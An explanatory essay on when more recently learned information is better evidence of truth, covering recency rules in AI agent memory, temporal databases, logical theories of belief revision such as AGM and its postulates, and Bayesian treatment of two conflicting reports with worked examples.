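# When Is More Recently Learned Information Better Evidence of Truth?

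## What "more recent" means, and why it might matter

An AI system might learn from one text that A heads a company and from another that B does. The company has one head at a time, so at least one of the claims is now false. Under a simple *recency rule*, the system believes whichever of two conflicting claims it learned more recently. The rule takes almost no effort to apply because it requires no knowledge of A, B, the company or the people who wrote the texts. People follow the same rule when they cross out an old phone number and write in a new one.

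Software makers have built the rule into products. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, often works with a separate store of facts. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) describes MemStrata, one such store from Yadav's own company. The software files each fact under a subject and a relation. If it holds "port 8000" for a service and then receives a statement with "port 8080", it retires 8000 without weighing one against the other. In *Zep*, a paper on another company's agent memory, Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) write that their software "consistently prioritizes new information" when two stored facts contradict each other.

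Such designs treat recency as evidence of truth. It may itself be evidence, or it may only tend to accompany something else that is, such as a change in the company's leadership or a better-informed source. In the second case, a system that relies on recency will go wrong whenever the two don't occur together, and the rule provides no way to detect this.

### Three senses of "recent"

*Acquisition order* is the order in which a system met its information, in training or within a prompt (the text that a user or program gives a model along with a question). *Document date* is when someone wrote or published the text containing a claim. *Reference time* is the time at which the claim is supposed to hold, as in "CEO in 2023". The three nearly coincide for a person who reads the paper every morning, which is probably why the recency rule feels so natural, but they can easily differ for a machine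 that takes in millions of documents.

Suppose that A ran the company from 2008 to 2019 and B has run it ever since. In 2026 the system takes in three texts, in the order of the rows:

| Text | Document date | Reference time | Head of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report on the company's results | 2024 | 2024 | B |
| Anniversary article on the company's early years | 2025 | 2010 | A |
| Trade magazine from a newly scanned archive | 2012 | 2012 | A |

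The scanned magazine is the most recent item by acquisition order, so the rule returns A. The anniversary article is the most recent by document date, so the rule returns A again. The news report is the most recent only by reference time, which gives B, who is the head today. The three texts are consistent, but a system creates a contradiction if it drops the years and stores "A heads the company" beside "B heads the company".

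A store that goes only by order of arrival, without recording years, would end up with A. Yadav's tests on changing facts could not expose this weakness. Each one supplies the old value, then the new value, and then a question about the current one, so the order of arrival always matches the order of the dates.

Database designers named two of these times decades ago. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines the valid time of a fact as the time when it is true in the reality that the database models, and its transaction time as the time during which the database holds it as current. Valid time corresponds to reference time, and the start of transaction time determines acquisition order. Users usually supply valid times and can get them wrong, whereas the system's clock supplies transaction times, which nobody can change afterwards.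 The two times diverge in the scanned archive. *post-graph-rag* (2026), a paper on a memory system with both timelines, points out that this happens whenever someone indexes a body of documents after the fact.

Document date fits neither definition. It is closest to what Snodgrass and Ahn, in *Temporal Databases* (1986), call user-defined time, a date that the database stores but does not interpret. Their example is the day a committee approved a promotion, which may differ from the day the promotion took effect or the day it was recorded. The date of a statement matters more in work on agent memory, because a phrase like "last Friday" can't be matched to a day without knowing when the speaker said it. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, therefore separates mention time from event time, and *Time and Space* (2026) describes a design with separate records of the time of mention, the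 time of occurrence and the period of validity.

### Drift, correction and late false data

Even with all the dates in hand, a system also needs some idea of why its two claims conflict. Three situations matter most here.

*Drift* is a change in the world that makes a once-true claim false. Suppose an older article says A heads a company and a newer one says B does, because A stepped down and B took over. Both articles were right when they were written. The claim with the later reference time is better evidence of who heads the company now, because the older one has had longer to go out of date. The older claim is still the one to use for who headed the company in 2015. Acquisition order doesn't affect either answer, so reading the older article last is no reason to think A is back in charge.

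A *correction* is a later statement that replaces an earlier one that somebody knows or believes was wrong from the start. Suppose a newspaper reports on Monday that A is the new head, and on Tuesday prints a notice that the new head is B and that its reporter had confused the names. Both items concern the same week, so we can't use reference time to choose between them. The notice deserves more trust because its author had seen Monday's claim and found a reason to reject it. Its lateness is a by-product of correcting an earlier mistake. An article that another journalist wrote on Tuesday without knowing about Monday's report would be just as late but would not have this advantage.

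Drift and correction call for different treatment of the older claim. Logicians distinguish the *update* of beliefs about a changed world from the *revision* of beliefs about a fixed one. Snodgrass and Ahn give the example of a university teacher called Merrie, whose rank is recorded in a database. She joins as an instructor in September 1973. In December the database records her promotion to full professor, but in February 1974 the staff discover that she was promoted only to assistant professor. Later entries replaced both "instructor" and "full professor", but Merrie was an instructor in the autumn of 1973 and had never been a full professor. A system that keeps only the newest entry loses that difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents keep both valid time and transaction time, because together they distinguish a claim that has been superseded from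 one that was always false.

Another entry records Merrie's promotion to associate professor, which took effect in June 1978 but reached the database only in December. For six months the newest record was out of date, although nobody had entered anything false. Fowler's *Temporal Patterns* (2005) gives an example that combines such a delay with a correction. A payroll office records an employee's rate as $100 a day from January 1. On March 15 it learns that the rate rose to $211 on February 15. On April 4 it learns that this report was wrong and that the new rate was $255. The office would therefore give the employee's rate on February 25 as $100 if asked before March 15, $211 if asked between then and April 4, and $255 after that. Each answer improves on the one before, first because the office has learned of a change and then because it has learned that the report of that change was wrong.

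If a careless or dishonest sender wrote the April message and the true rate is $211, the sequence of entries is the same as before, but the newest one is false. That entry is *late false data*, meaning false material that reaches a system after the true material, by accident or design. In the running example, a blogger might copy A's name from an old page into a new post, or someone with an interest in the company might publish a false announcement. A system that follows the recency rule would then replace a true belief with a false one. A forger could exploit the rule by making sure the false material arrives last. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) warn of a related danger in *MILLSTONE*: whoever controls a source that a web-searching AI system treats as authoritative gains great power over its answers.

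Whether to trust the later item therefore depends on the situation. Under drift, it is better evidence about the present, provided that it describes a later time. If it is a correction, it is better evidence even about the past, because of what its author knew. If it is false data that arrived late, the earlier item should be preferred for every date.

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea, that the cause of a conflict should decide the response, to classify conflicting search results. When pages disagree about how many countries recognise same-sex marriage because some pages are old, a model should favour the up-to-date figure. It should disregard a page that gives the wrong release date for a season of a television series. The classification also covers answers that differ but are compatible. If A chairs the board and B is chief executive, saying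 loosely that each "heads" the organisation makes two true answers seem to contradict each other.

This scheme, which *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) also uses, has no separate category for corrections. *Misinformation* there means that some sources on a factual question are wrong, regardless of which came first. The label would cover both an error followed by its correction and a truth followed by a fabrication. The recency rule gives the right answer in the first case and the wrong answer in the second, so this report needs to distinguish them by whether the true or the false item came first.

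### How a language model comes by its information

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it predicts a body of text better. This also stores facts in the parameters, such as who runs a company. *Pretraining* is the first, broad stage of training, and *fine-tuning* is later training on a smaller, selected set of data.

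*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the whole training recipe for one family of models, including the data. Pretraining ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Next came a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, then 50 or 100 billion more to accustom the models to long documents, and then several kinds of fine-tuning. The developers picked the material for the later stages to strengthen skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, so a text learned later is not necessarily newer. A developer can deliberately make acquisition order match the calendar, for example by fine-tuning a model on this month's news.

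Developers usually shuffle pretraining documents, so a model doesn't see them in order of date. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) traces this habit to classical statistics, where assuming random order makes proofs tractable, and contrasts it with childhood, when people don't encounter sentences in random order. Shuffling also makes it unclear which fact was learned later. If A and B are well known, their names appear in thousands of documents scattered through the run, and which name comes last is random, so it is hard to say what "the fact learned later" would refer to.

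To study the effect of order, researchers have to set it themselves. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) wrote records for 25,000 invented people covering the years 2000 to 2024. Birthdays and birthplaces never change in these records, universities and fields of study change a few times, and employers change more often. The researchers trained some models on each person's records in chronological order and others on the same records in shuffled order. They also varied whether the year appeared at the start of all, half, or none of the records. When the records are chronological and have no years, their order is the only information about time. When they are shuffled and have no years, they list several employers for one person, and neither the wording nor the order shows which is current.

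The remaining way for a model to get information is through its prompt, which it uses without any change to its parameters. The prompt always comes after training, so it is last in acquisition order. Often it is also newer in the other two senses, and *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as a common reason why a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. But a search tool can just as well put the scanned magazine of 2012 into the prompt of a model that learned about B in pretraining. Two search results in the same prompt can also contradict each other, and their order may reflect only the search engine's ranking.

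### Reliability, odds and log odds

A later item may justify a large or small change in a system's belief. The *reliability* of a report is the probability that it was right about the time it describes. If a trade magazine names the correct head in 95 cases out of 100, its reports of who is head have a reliability of 0.95. As the 2012 issue ages, it remains just as likely to have been right about 2012, but the person it named becomes less likely to still be in office. A system that doesn't separate these two probabilities will treat an old but careful source as a careless one.

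The *odds* of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. If the probability that B heads the company is 0.8, the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, or four to one. The *log odds* are the natural logarithm of that number:

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

For B this gives ln 4, about 1.39. A probability of one half gives log odds of zero, and a claim more likely false than true has negative log odds. Log odds are convenient because you can add those of independent pieces of evidence, which is how the rule for two conflicting reports works. A piece of evidence that raises a claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 1.39 to its log odds, and a second, equally strong and independent piece raises the probability to about 0.94.

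## Logical theories of belief change and the priority of new information

Since the 1980s, logicians have tried to state how a rational agent should change its beliefs. Most start from the AGM theory, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. It requires the agent to accept whatever it has just learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces the field to computer scientists' procedures for updating databases and philosophers' work on how scientific theories and probability judgements ought to change.

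### The AGM theory and the success postulate

The theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. An agent that believes "A heads the company" and "the head of the company lives in Leeds" therefore believes "A lives in Leeds". No real reasoner draws every consequence of its beliefs, but the idealisation simplifies the mathematics.

An agent can change such a set in three ways. *Expansion* adds a sentence and removes nothing. *Contraction* removes a sentence, along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest. *Revision* adds a sentence and removes whatever would contradict it. The usual definition builds revision out of the other two operations:

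K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

K is the agent's set of beliefs, p is a new sentence, and ¬p is its negation. To revise K by p (written K * p), the agent first contracts K by ¬p (÷) and then expands the result by p (+).

Suppose the agent believes that A heads the company and that the company has only one head, which together imply that B doesn't head it. If the agent then learns that B does, the agent has to give up one of the two beliefs, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Gärdenfors proposed that the agent rank its beliefs by how much they help in inquiry and deliberation, so that general laws usually outrank single facts. With such a ranking, the agent would keep the belief that the company has only one head and drop the belief that A heads it.

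AGM revision has six basic requirements, or *postulates*. One is that if the new sentence doesn't conflict with the old beliefs, the agent simply adds it. Another, the *success postulate*, requires the agent to believe p after revising by p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the most controversial of the six, because an agent may reasonably find some statements so implausible that nothing could make it believe them.

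The problem with success appears when an agent revises its beliefs more than once. If the agent revises by "not p" and then by p, it must end up believing p. If the same two reports arrive in the opposite order, it must end up believing "not p". Order alone determines the result, because the calculation uses nothing about who made the reports or how they knew. Even after a thousand reports of "not p", a single report of p is enough to make the agent believe p.

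An agent that revises its beliefs whenever new information arrives, and obeys the success postulate, is therefore following the recency rule. AGM doesn't derive this rule from anything more basic. *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher, 2006) identifies two assumptions behind the theory: that new evidence describes a static world, and that it is more reliable than the agent's prior beliefs. If the second assumption holds, the agent should believe the newest report, but an agent with two conflicting texts still needs to find out whether that report is more reliable.

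### A changed world or a mistaken belief

The success postulate is easier to defend when the world has changed. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) argued that no single set of postulates suits every kind of belief change. They therefore distinguished *revision*, which changes beliefs about a fixed world, from *update*, which changes beliefs to reflect a change in the world.

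Their best-known example concerns a room with a book and a magazine. The agent believes that exactly one of the two is on the floor, but not which. It then sends in a robot to put the book on the floor. Compare this with a case in which nobody moves anything and a visitor merely reports seeing the book on the floor:

| What the room might be like at first | After the visitor's report (revision) | After the robot's action (update) |
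|---|---|---|
| Only the book is on the floor | Still possible | Only the book is on the floor |
| Only the magazine is on the floor | Ruled out | Both are on the floor |

The visitor's report rules out one of the two possibilities, so the agent can conclude that the magazine is not on the floor. The robot's action changes the room whichever possibility holds, so it rules out neither, and the agent cannot tell whether the magazine is on the floor. An agent that treated the action as a report would conclude without evidence that the magazine is not on the floor.

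In both cases the agent accepts that the book is on the floor, but for different reasons. In an update, the new sentence takes priority because it describes a later time, as with drift. In a revision, the agent needs some reason to think the new sentence is more accurate, so Konieczny, in *Dynamics of Beliefs*, reserves revision for more reliable evidence.

Some programmers have built the priority of newer information into software for changing environments. Eiter, Fink and colleagues, in *On Properties of Update Sequences Based on Causal Rejection*, studied programs made of if-then rules. When two applicable rules give opposite conclusions, the more recent rule overrides the older one. Suppose a program contains "if the power is on, the lamp is lit" and "the power is on", and "the lamp is not lit" is then added. The new statement overrides the rule about the lamp, but "the power is on" still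 stands. The researchers found that such programs violate many of the postulates that logicians had proposed for revision.

A single observation can also call for both kinds of change. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2011) gives the example of an agent that dips litmus paper into a beaker and sees it turn red. Dipping changed the colour of the paper, which calls for an update. But the agent also learns from the red colour that the beaker held acid before the dip. In a second version, the agent believes that it is holding litmus paper, dips it and finds that it stays white. The agent should conclude that the paper was never litmus paper. If it adjusted only its beliefs about the present, it could end up believing in litmus paper that doesn't react to acids or bases. In both versions, the latest observation is mainly evidence about an earlier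 time.

### Four postulates for repeated revision

AGM says little about what should become of older information after several revisions. Jin and Thielscher point out that an agent could forget everything it believed whenever a new report contradicted any of it, and still satisfy every AGM postulate. In 1997 Darwiche and Pearl proposed four further postulates to rule out unreasonable behaviour of this kind. Booth and Meyer (2006), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, explain them in words, roughly as follows:

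- C1: If the later report implies the earlier one, the earlier one is redundant. An agent that hears "the head is a lawyer" and then "the head is a tax lawyer" should believe just what it would have believed after hearing only "the head is a tax lawyer".
- C2: If the later report contradicts the earlier one, the agent should again believe just what it would have believed after hearing only the later one.
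- C3: If the later report alone would have led the agent to believe the earlier one, the agent should still believe the earlier one after hearing both.
- C4: A report should not help to defeat itself. If the later report alone would not have led the agent to reject the earlier one, hearing both should not do so either.

Success requires only that the agent believe the later of two contradictory reports, while C2 also requires that the earlier report make no difference to the resulting beliefs.

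This helps when the earlier report was a mistake. Suppose the forgetful agent believes that B heads the company and that the company is based in Leeds. Somebody wrongly tells it that B is not the head, and it loses both beliefs. Somebody else then corrects the mistake, and the agent again believes that B is the head but still doesn't know where the company is based. C2 rules this out, because the agent would have kept its belief about Leeds if it had heard only the correction. Jin and Thielscher prove that the forgetful agent satisfies C1, C3 and C4, so C2 is the only one of the four that excludes it.

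But C2 also makes agents discard information that they have no reason to doubt. *Non-Prioritized Iterated Revision* (Schwind and Konieczny, 2020) repeats an example about a circuit with an adder and a multiplier. An agent with no information about either learns that "the adder and the multiplier are both working", and then that "the adder is not working". Because the second sentence contradicts the first, C2 requires the agent to believe only what it would have believed after hearing the second alone. The second sentence doesn't mention the multiplier, so the agent has to forget that the multiplier works.

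Lehmann, whom Schwind and Konieczny quote, traced the disagreement over C2 to two reasons for withdrawing a claim. An agent may discover that the source was unreliable, which leaves no reason to keep anything the source said. Or it may learn that one detail was wrong, in which case the rest is probably still right. Suppose a magazine gives a company's head, address and number of employees. If a later article names a different head, the agent should keep the address. If the magazine turns out to be a parody, the agent should drop all three claims. C2 suits the parody case but not the wrong detail, and the agent can't tell from the order of the reports which case it is in.

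### "Most recent is best" and "more recent is better"

Booth and Meyer distinguish two strengths of the recency rule. Success expresses the weaker idea that the "most recent is best", meaning that the newest report takes priority over all earlier ones. The stronger idea is that "more recent is better", meaning that every report takes priority over all earlier ones. *Lexicographic revision*, a method Nayak introduced, follows the stronger idea.

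In this method, the agent ranks all the situations it considers possible, from most to least plausible. When a report arrives, the agent moves every situation in which the report is true above every situation in which it is false, keeping the old order within each group. The agent then believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked situations.

*Natural revision*, usually credited to Boutilier, changes as little as possible. The agent moves only the most plausible situations that fit the report to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking alone. Darwiche and Pearl used a story about a strange animal to criticise it. The animal looks like a bird, so the agent believes that it is one. As it comes closer, the agent sees that it is red. An expert then examines it and says that it isn't a bird. The table shows the ranking before and after the agent sees the colour:

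| Plausibility | Before seeing the colour | After "red", natural revision | After "red", lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Red bird; bird of another colour | Red bird | Red bird |
| Second | Red non-bird; non-bird of another colour | Bird of another colour | Red non-bird |
| Third | | Red non-bird; non-bird of another colour | Bird of another colour |
| Fourth | | | Non-bird of another colour |

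When the expert rules out birds, the agent looks for the most plausible non-bird. Under natural revision, red non-birds and non-birds of other colours are equally plausible, so the agent no longer believes that the animal is red, although it saw the colour clearly. Under lexicographic revision, red non-birds are more plausible, so the agent keeps its belief. Giving the more recent observation a lasting advantage helps here.

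Booth and Meyer respond with an example in which the same advantage does harm. Visitors to a wildlife park see a distant creature that is clearly red. A local person tells them that if it is red, it is a bird. The creature comes closer, and they see that it isn't a bird. The two most recent items, "if red, then a bird" and "not a bird", are consistent and together imply that the creature is not red. Lexicographic revision therefore makes the visitors give up what they saw in favour of the local person's generalisation, because they heard the generalisation later. If the local person had spoken before they saw the colour, the same method would have kept "red" and dropped the generalisation.

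Booth and Meyer's method, *restrained revision*, gives the right answer in both stories. It gives the agent's older beliefs as much weight as Booth and Meyer's postulates allow, but it satisfies success, so the agent still accepts the newest report whenever it directly contradicts those beliefs. Jin and Thielscher consider the stronger rule suitable only when the agent has full confidence in the new evidence, but an agent with that confidence doesn't need to know when the evidence arrived.

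### Ranking reports by reliability

Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, argue that an agent in an unchanging world has no reason to favour recent reports. They trace the preference to two assumptions in work on repeated revision, that the agent revises its beliefs as soon as each report arrives and that it always accepts the new report (the "success" assumption). Together these assumptions rank later reports above earlier ones. This ranking is reasonable when events keep changing the world, but in a static world the same reports could have arrived in a different order without any difference in the facts.

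Their example is an answering machine with three messages, each from a friend independently describing a party that the owner missed. Nobody would believe the third friend over the first just because the third called last. In history, an older report of an ancient event may even deserve more weight than a newer one, other things being equal, because its author was closer to the event. By the same reasoning, a magazine printed in 2012 is probably a better guide to who headed a company that year than an article written in 2025.

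Delgrande and colleagues accept that later reports are more reliable in some settings, but regard these as special cases. Schwind and Konieczny suggest two such cases, the development of scientific theories and lessons at school. Both fit the idea that recency is a proxy for other reasons to trust information, since a later scientific theory usually has more evidence behind it and a teacher deliberately gives a simple account before a more accurate one.

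Delgrande and colleagues propose *prioritized merging*, which ranks reports by reliability instead of recency and treats the agent's prior beliefs as reports too. The agent starts with the most reliable level and works down, and nothing at a lower level can overturn what it accepted at a higher one. Conflicts within a level need a separate rule. Suppose the first and third friends say that Carla was at the party and the second says that she wasn't. If all three are equally reliable, the agent leaves the question open under a cautious rule, but sides with the two who say she was there under a rule that counts reports. If the second friend hosted the party and therefore ranks higher, the agent believes that Carla wasn't there. Under the success postulate, it would believe that she was, simply because the third friend called last.

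Ordinary repeated revision is a special case of this scheme, in which every level holds exactly one report and later reports always have higher levels. Delgrande and colleagues also prove that C1, C3 and C4 follow from their postulates for merging, though the controversial C2 does not. C1, C3 and C4 therefore don't depend on time, and they remain sensible if we replace "later" with "more reliable".

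Because a higher level always overrides a lower one in this scheme, no number of reports from fairly good sources can outweigh one report from a slightly better source. The paper proposing the scheme acknowledges this weakness and suggests softer priorities as a topic for further work. But levels only rank sources, and weighing several reports against one requires numbers, which probability theory supplies.

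### Two defences of the success postulate

An argument about static worlds has practical importance even though real worlds change. Friedman and Halpern (1999), in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, argue that what must be static for revision is the sentences, not the world. An agent can therefore use revision in a changing world if it dates its sentences, replacing "the block is on the table", which can change from true to false, with "at time 0 the block is on the table", whose truth is fixed.

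Adding dates to sentences strengthens the case against recency. Many conflicts disappear, like the one between the texts naming A and B, which arose only when a system dropped the years. Any contradiction that remains, such as two different names for the head on the same day in 2024, concerns a fixed fact, so the argument about the answering machine applies to it. An agent that knows only who was head in 2015 still has to judge whether that person is likely to be head today, but that depends on how often heads of companies change, not on when the agent read about them.

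A second defence appeals to what "new information" means in AGM. Gärdenfors treated a belief set as everything the agent accepts as true, so the agent revises by a sentence only after accepting it. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, a critique first presented in 1996, agree that success then makes sense, but add that observing something isn't always enough for accepting it. Their example is a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. The scientist drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together, but will probably not abandon the theory after one trial.

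They also consider a stricter version, in which the agent knows everything it observes, and whatever it knows is true. The success postulate holds because the agent believes what it knows. But true sentences can't contradict each other, so the agent can never observe "not p" about a fixed fact and later observe p. This defence therefore keeps the postulate by excluding the case in which it would favour the more recent of two conflicting observations.

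Delgrande and colleagues describe a similar reading, in which the agent combines certain facts about a particular case with general expectations. An agent that learns that Tweety is a bird may guess that Tweety flies, then withdraw the guess when it learns that Tweety is a penguin. The second fact changes the agent's conclusion without contradicting the first. The agent would also conclude that Tweety doesn't fly if it learned the two facts in the opposite order.

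This reading can accommodate unreliable sources if the agent is careful about what it treats as observed. Friedman and Halpern suggest separating what a sensor shows from the state of the world it measures. With texts, the agent would treat as certain only that the magazine names A and that the news report names B, which are both true even though the texts disagree. It must then use what it knows about magazines and news reports to work out who heads the company. The order in which it read the two texts matters only if that order is evidence of their reliability.

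### Theories that can reject new information

Other logicians have dropped the success postulate. *A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision* (Hansson 1999) defines non-prioritized belief revision as revision in which new information gets no special priority for being new. Two early proposals filter new information before ordinary revision. In Makinson's *screened revision*, the agent protects a core of beliefs and rejects any report that contradicts it. In *credibility-limited revision*, the agent decides in advance which sentences are credible enough to accept, and ignores the rest.

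Such a filter could stop some late false data. An agent with a protected belief that no robot has ever headed the company would reject a report that one has just taken over. But a false report that another ordinary manager has taken over contradicts nothing in the core and looks credible. Once it passes the filter, success requires the agent to accept it, so it replaces the true belief. The filter tests whether a report is believable without comparing the evidence for it with the evidence for the earlier report.

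*Improvement operators* change beliefs gradually. A new report becomes somewhat more plausible each time it arrives, and the agent believes it only after enough repetitions. The order of reports can still affect the result. Schwind and Konieczny show that, for three such operators, an agent that starts with no beliefs and receives p, p and "not p" ends up undecided, whereas one that receives "not p", p and p ends up believing p.

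Schwind and Konieczny therefore add a requirement of *commutativity*, meaning that the same reports must lead to the same beliefs in any order. They illustrate it with Yuko, who asks friends about two products. Agathe recommends the first product and Betty recommends the second. Charlie advises against both, and five other friends agree with him. Finally, two friends recommend both products. Under ordinary revision, Yuko would believe Charlie over Agathe and Betty as soon as his message arrived, and would end up believing the last two friends. One of the order-independent methods instead picks the conclusion that contradicts the fewest messages. "Neither product is good" contradicts four messages, "both are good" contradicts six, and "only one is good" contradicts nine. Yuko should therefore buy neither, whatever the order of the replies.

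Suppose one agent has heard p once and another has heard it five times, and both believe p. If each then hears "not p", a method that counts reports should leave the first agent undecided and the second still believing p. A ranking of situations by plausibility can't represent this difference, because the ranking is the same for both agents. Schwind and Konieczny prove that no order-independent method of the general kind they study can work from such a ranking alone. The agent must also store how strongly the reports support each possibility. A memory system that overwrites an old value with a new one loses this information.

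Counting messages assumes that they are equally reliable and independent. If Charlie's five supporters only repeated what Charlie had told them, their messages shouldn't count as five more pieces of evidence. Schwind and Konieczny assume that an outside process selects the reports that are credible enough to include, and that there are no known differences in credibility among them. Delgrande and colleagues allow differences but take the reliability of each report as given. Neither theory explains how an agent could learn which sources to trust.

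Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, try to infer sources' expertise from the reports themselves. In their example, a blood test shows that patient 1 has a certain condition. Dr. A then says that patient 2 also has it, and Dr. B disagrees. Without more information, an agent can't choose between the doctors. It then learns that Dr. A had earlier said that patient 1 did *not* have the condition. The blood test contradicts this, which gives the agent reason to doubt Dr. A's expertise on the condition, so it may prefer Dr. B's opinion about patient 2. One of the theory's basic postulates requires that the order of the reports not affect the agent's beliefs.

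The inference depends on strong assumptions. Singleton and Booth assume that all sources are honest, so that false reports come only from a lack of expertise, and that a source's expertise is the same in every case. A forger who reports accurately for years and then lies once would violate both assumptions. Their theory also includes one source that is always right, and in the hospital example the agent could not have assessed Dr. A without that source. For texts about a company, an official register might serve the same purpose, but the agent would need a reason from outside the theory to trust it.

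## Two conflicting reports: what Bayes' rule says

Probability theory replaces all-or-nothing belief with degrees of confidence. An agent starts with a probability for each claim, its *prior*. After learning something, it moves to the probability that the claim has given what it learned. Philosophers call this step *conditioning*, and Bayes' rule is the formula for it. The rule is shortest in terms of odds, with P for probability:

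new odds of a claim = old odds × P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

The fraction on the right is the *Bayes factor* of the evidence. It measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim, whatever the agent believed before.

### The order of the evidence

Suppose either A or B heads the company, an agent finds the two equally likely, and the head has not changed. A newsletter that is right 80% of the time names B, and a magazine that is right 90% of the time names A. The newsletter's report multiplies the odds of B by 4 (0.8 / 0.2), and the magazine's divides them by 9 (0.9 / 0.1). An agent that reads the newsletter first goes from 50% to 80% confidence in B, then down to 31%. An agent that reads the magazine first goes from 50% to 10%, then up to 31%. Under the success postulate, the two agents would have ended up with opposite beliefs.

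The result holds for any two pieces of evidence, independent or not. If an agent conditions on E1 and then on E2, the probability of a claim H becomes

P(H and E2, given E1) / P(E2, given E1) = P(H and E1 and E2) / P(E1 and E2)

The right-hand side stays the same when E1 and E2 trade places.

The order of the reports can itself be evidence, for instance if the agent knows that a news agency sends out corrections after the original stories. The agent should then condition on the order too.

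### Jeffrey conditioning

Ordinary conditioning treats the evidence as certain, but evidence is often vague. An agent might catch sight of a blurred headline that seems to name B. For such cases the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a different method. The agent first decides how probable each answer to the affected question has become, then adjusts its other beliefs to fit:

new P(H) = new P(B) × P(H, given B) + new P(A) × P(H, given A)

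Suppose the agent thinks the company will move to Leeds with probability 0.9 under B and 0.2 under A. If the headline raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.8, the probability of the move rises from 0.55 to 0.76.

With this method, order seems to matter. Say that one glimpse raises the probability of B from 50% to 80%, and a second lowers it back to 50%. If the same two figures come in the opposite order, the probability stays at 50% and then rises to 80%. The agent ends up with whichever figure came last, just as under the recency rule. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, illustrate the opposite intuition with someone who reads two newspaper columns and has the same information in the end, whichever column came first.

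In *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, Wagner traces the puzzle to the mistaken assumption that the same evidence should always lead to the same final probability. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already pointed out the mistake in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. The final probability reflects everything the agent knows, including what it knew before. A glimpse that lowers the probability of B from 80% to 50% is substantial evidence for A, because it cuts the odds of B from 4:1 to 1:1. If that glimpse had come first, it would have lowered B from 50% to 20%, and the other glimpse would then have raised B to 50%, the same result as in the original order.

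In 1978 Hartry Field rewrote Jeffrey's formula in terms of ratios between new and old odds, which are Bayes factors. Wagner shows that updates with the same Bayes factors lead to the same beliefs in either order, even when the two pieces of evidence concern different questions. In one of Wagner's numerical examples, the same evidence raises a probability from about 45% to 50% when it comes second, and has to raise it from 50% to about 55% when it comes first. Jeffrey had tried to use ratios of probabilities instead of odds, but these don't carry over from one starting point to another, since evidence that doubles a probability of 0.4 can't double a probability of 0.6.

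Lange (2000) gives another defence of Jeffrey's method in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative*. As Cassell (2019) summarises it in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, swapping the agent's successive probabilities doesn't swap the experiences behind them, so the two sequences contain different information. Cassell objects that this defence makes the inputs to Jeffrey's method defective compared with those of ordinary conditioning. Neither argument gives a reason to trust an experience more because it came later.

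Bayes factors have to measure new evidence. Field treated a Bayes factor as the effect of a particular sensory stimulus, and Daniel Garber objected that an agent could then become almost certain of something by staring at it repeatedly. Wagner keeps Field's mathematics but drops that interpretation. A second look at the same blurred headline, or a second copy of the same article, adds little new evidence.

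### A rule for two reports

Drift changes the calculation. Suppose an older report names A as head of the company and a newer one names B. Call their reliabilities r1 and r2, and let h be the probability that the post changed hands between them. The older report is right about the present only if it was right to begin with and nothing has changed since:

s = r1 × (1 − h)

Many people might head the company, so let n be the number of wrong names that a report could give, all equally likely. Before seeing either report, the agent has no favourite. There are then three possibilities:

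- If B is the head now, the newer report is right and the older one gives one particular wrong name. The probability of this pair of reports is r2 × (1 − s) / n.
- If A is the head now, the older report is right and the newer one gives a particular wrong name, which has probability s × (1 − r2) / n.
- If somebody else is the head, both reports give particular wrong names, with probability (1 − s) × (1 − r2) / n². But n − 1 other people could be the head, and adding up their shares leaves roughly (1 − s) × (1 − r2) / n.

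All three expressions contain 1/n, so it cancels. The table shows the remaining weights, with an example in which both sources are right 90% of the time and the post had a 30% chance of changing hands, so s = 0.63.

| Head of the company now | Weight | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | r2 (1 − s) | 0.9 × 0.37 = 0.333 | 77% |
| A | s (1 − r2) | 0.63 × 0.1 = 0.063 | 15% |
| Somebody else | (1 − r2)(1 − s) | 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.037 | 9% |

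(The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.) The newer report is more likely to be true than the older one exactly when r2 is greater than s. Its lead in log odds is the log odds of r2 minus the log odds of s, or 2.20 − 0.53 = 1.67 in the example.

If nothing can have changed and the sources are equally reliable, then r2 = s and the two reports are equally likely to be true. With 90% reliability, the probabilities are about 47% for A, 47% for B and 5% for somebody else. The newer report is more likely to be true in the table only because of the 30% chance of change.

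An older report from a better source can be stronger evidence than a newer one, even with a moderate chance of change. If the older report has a reliability of 0.95, the newer one has 0.8, and the chance of change is 10%, then s is 0.855. A is now more likely than B, at 54% to 37%. B would be more likely only if the chance of change exceeded about 16%. An agent that knows only which report is newer can't distinguish this case from the one in the table.

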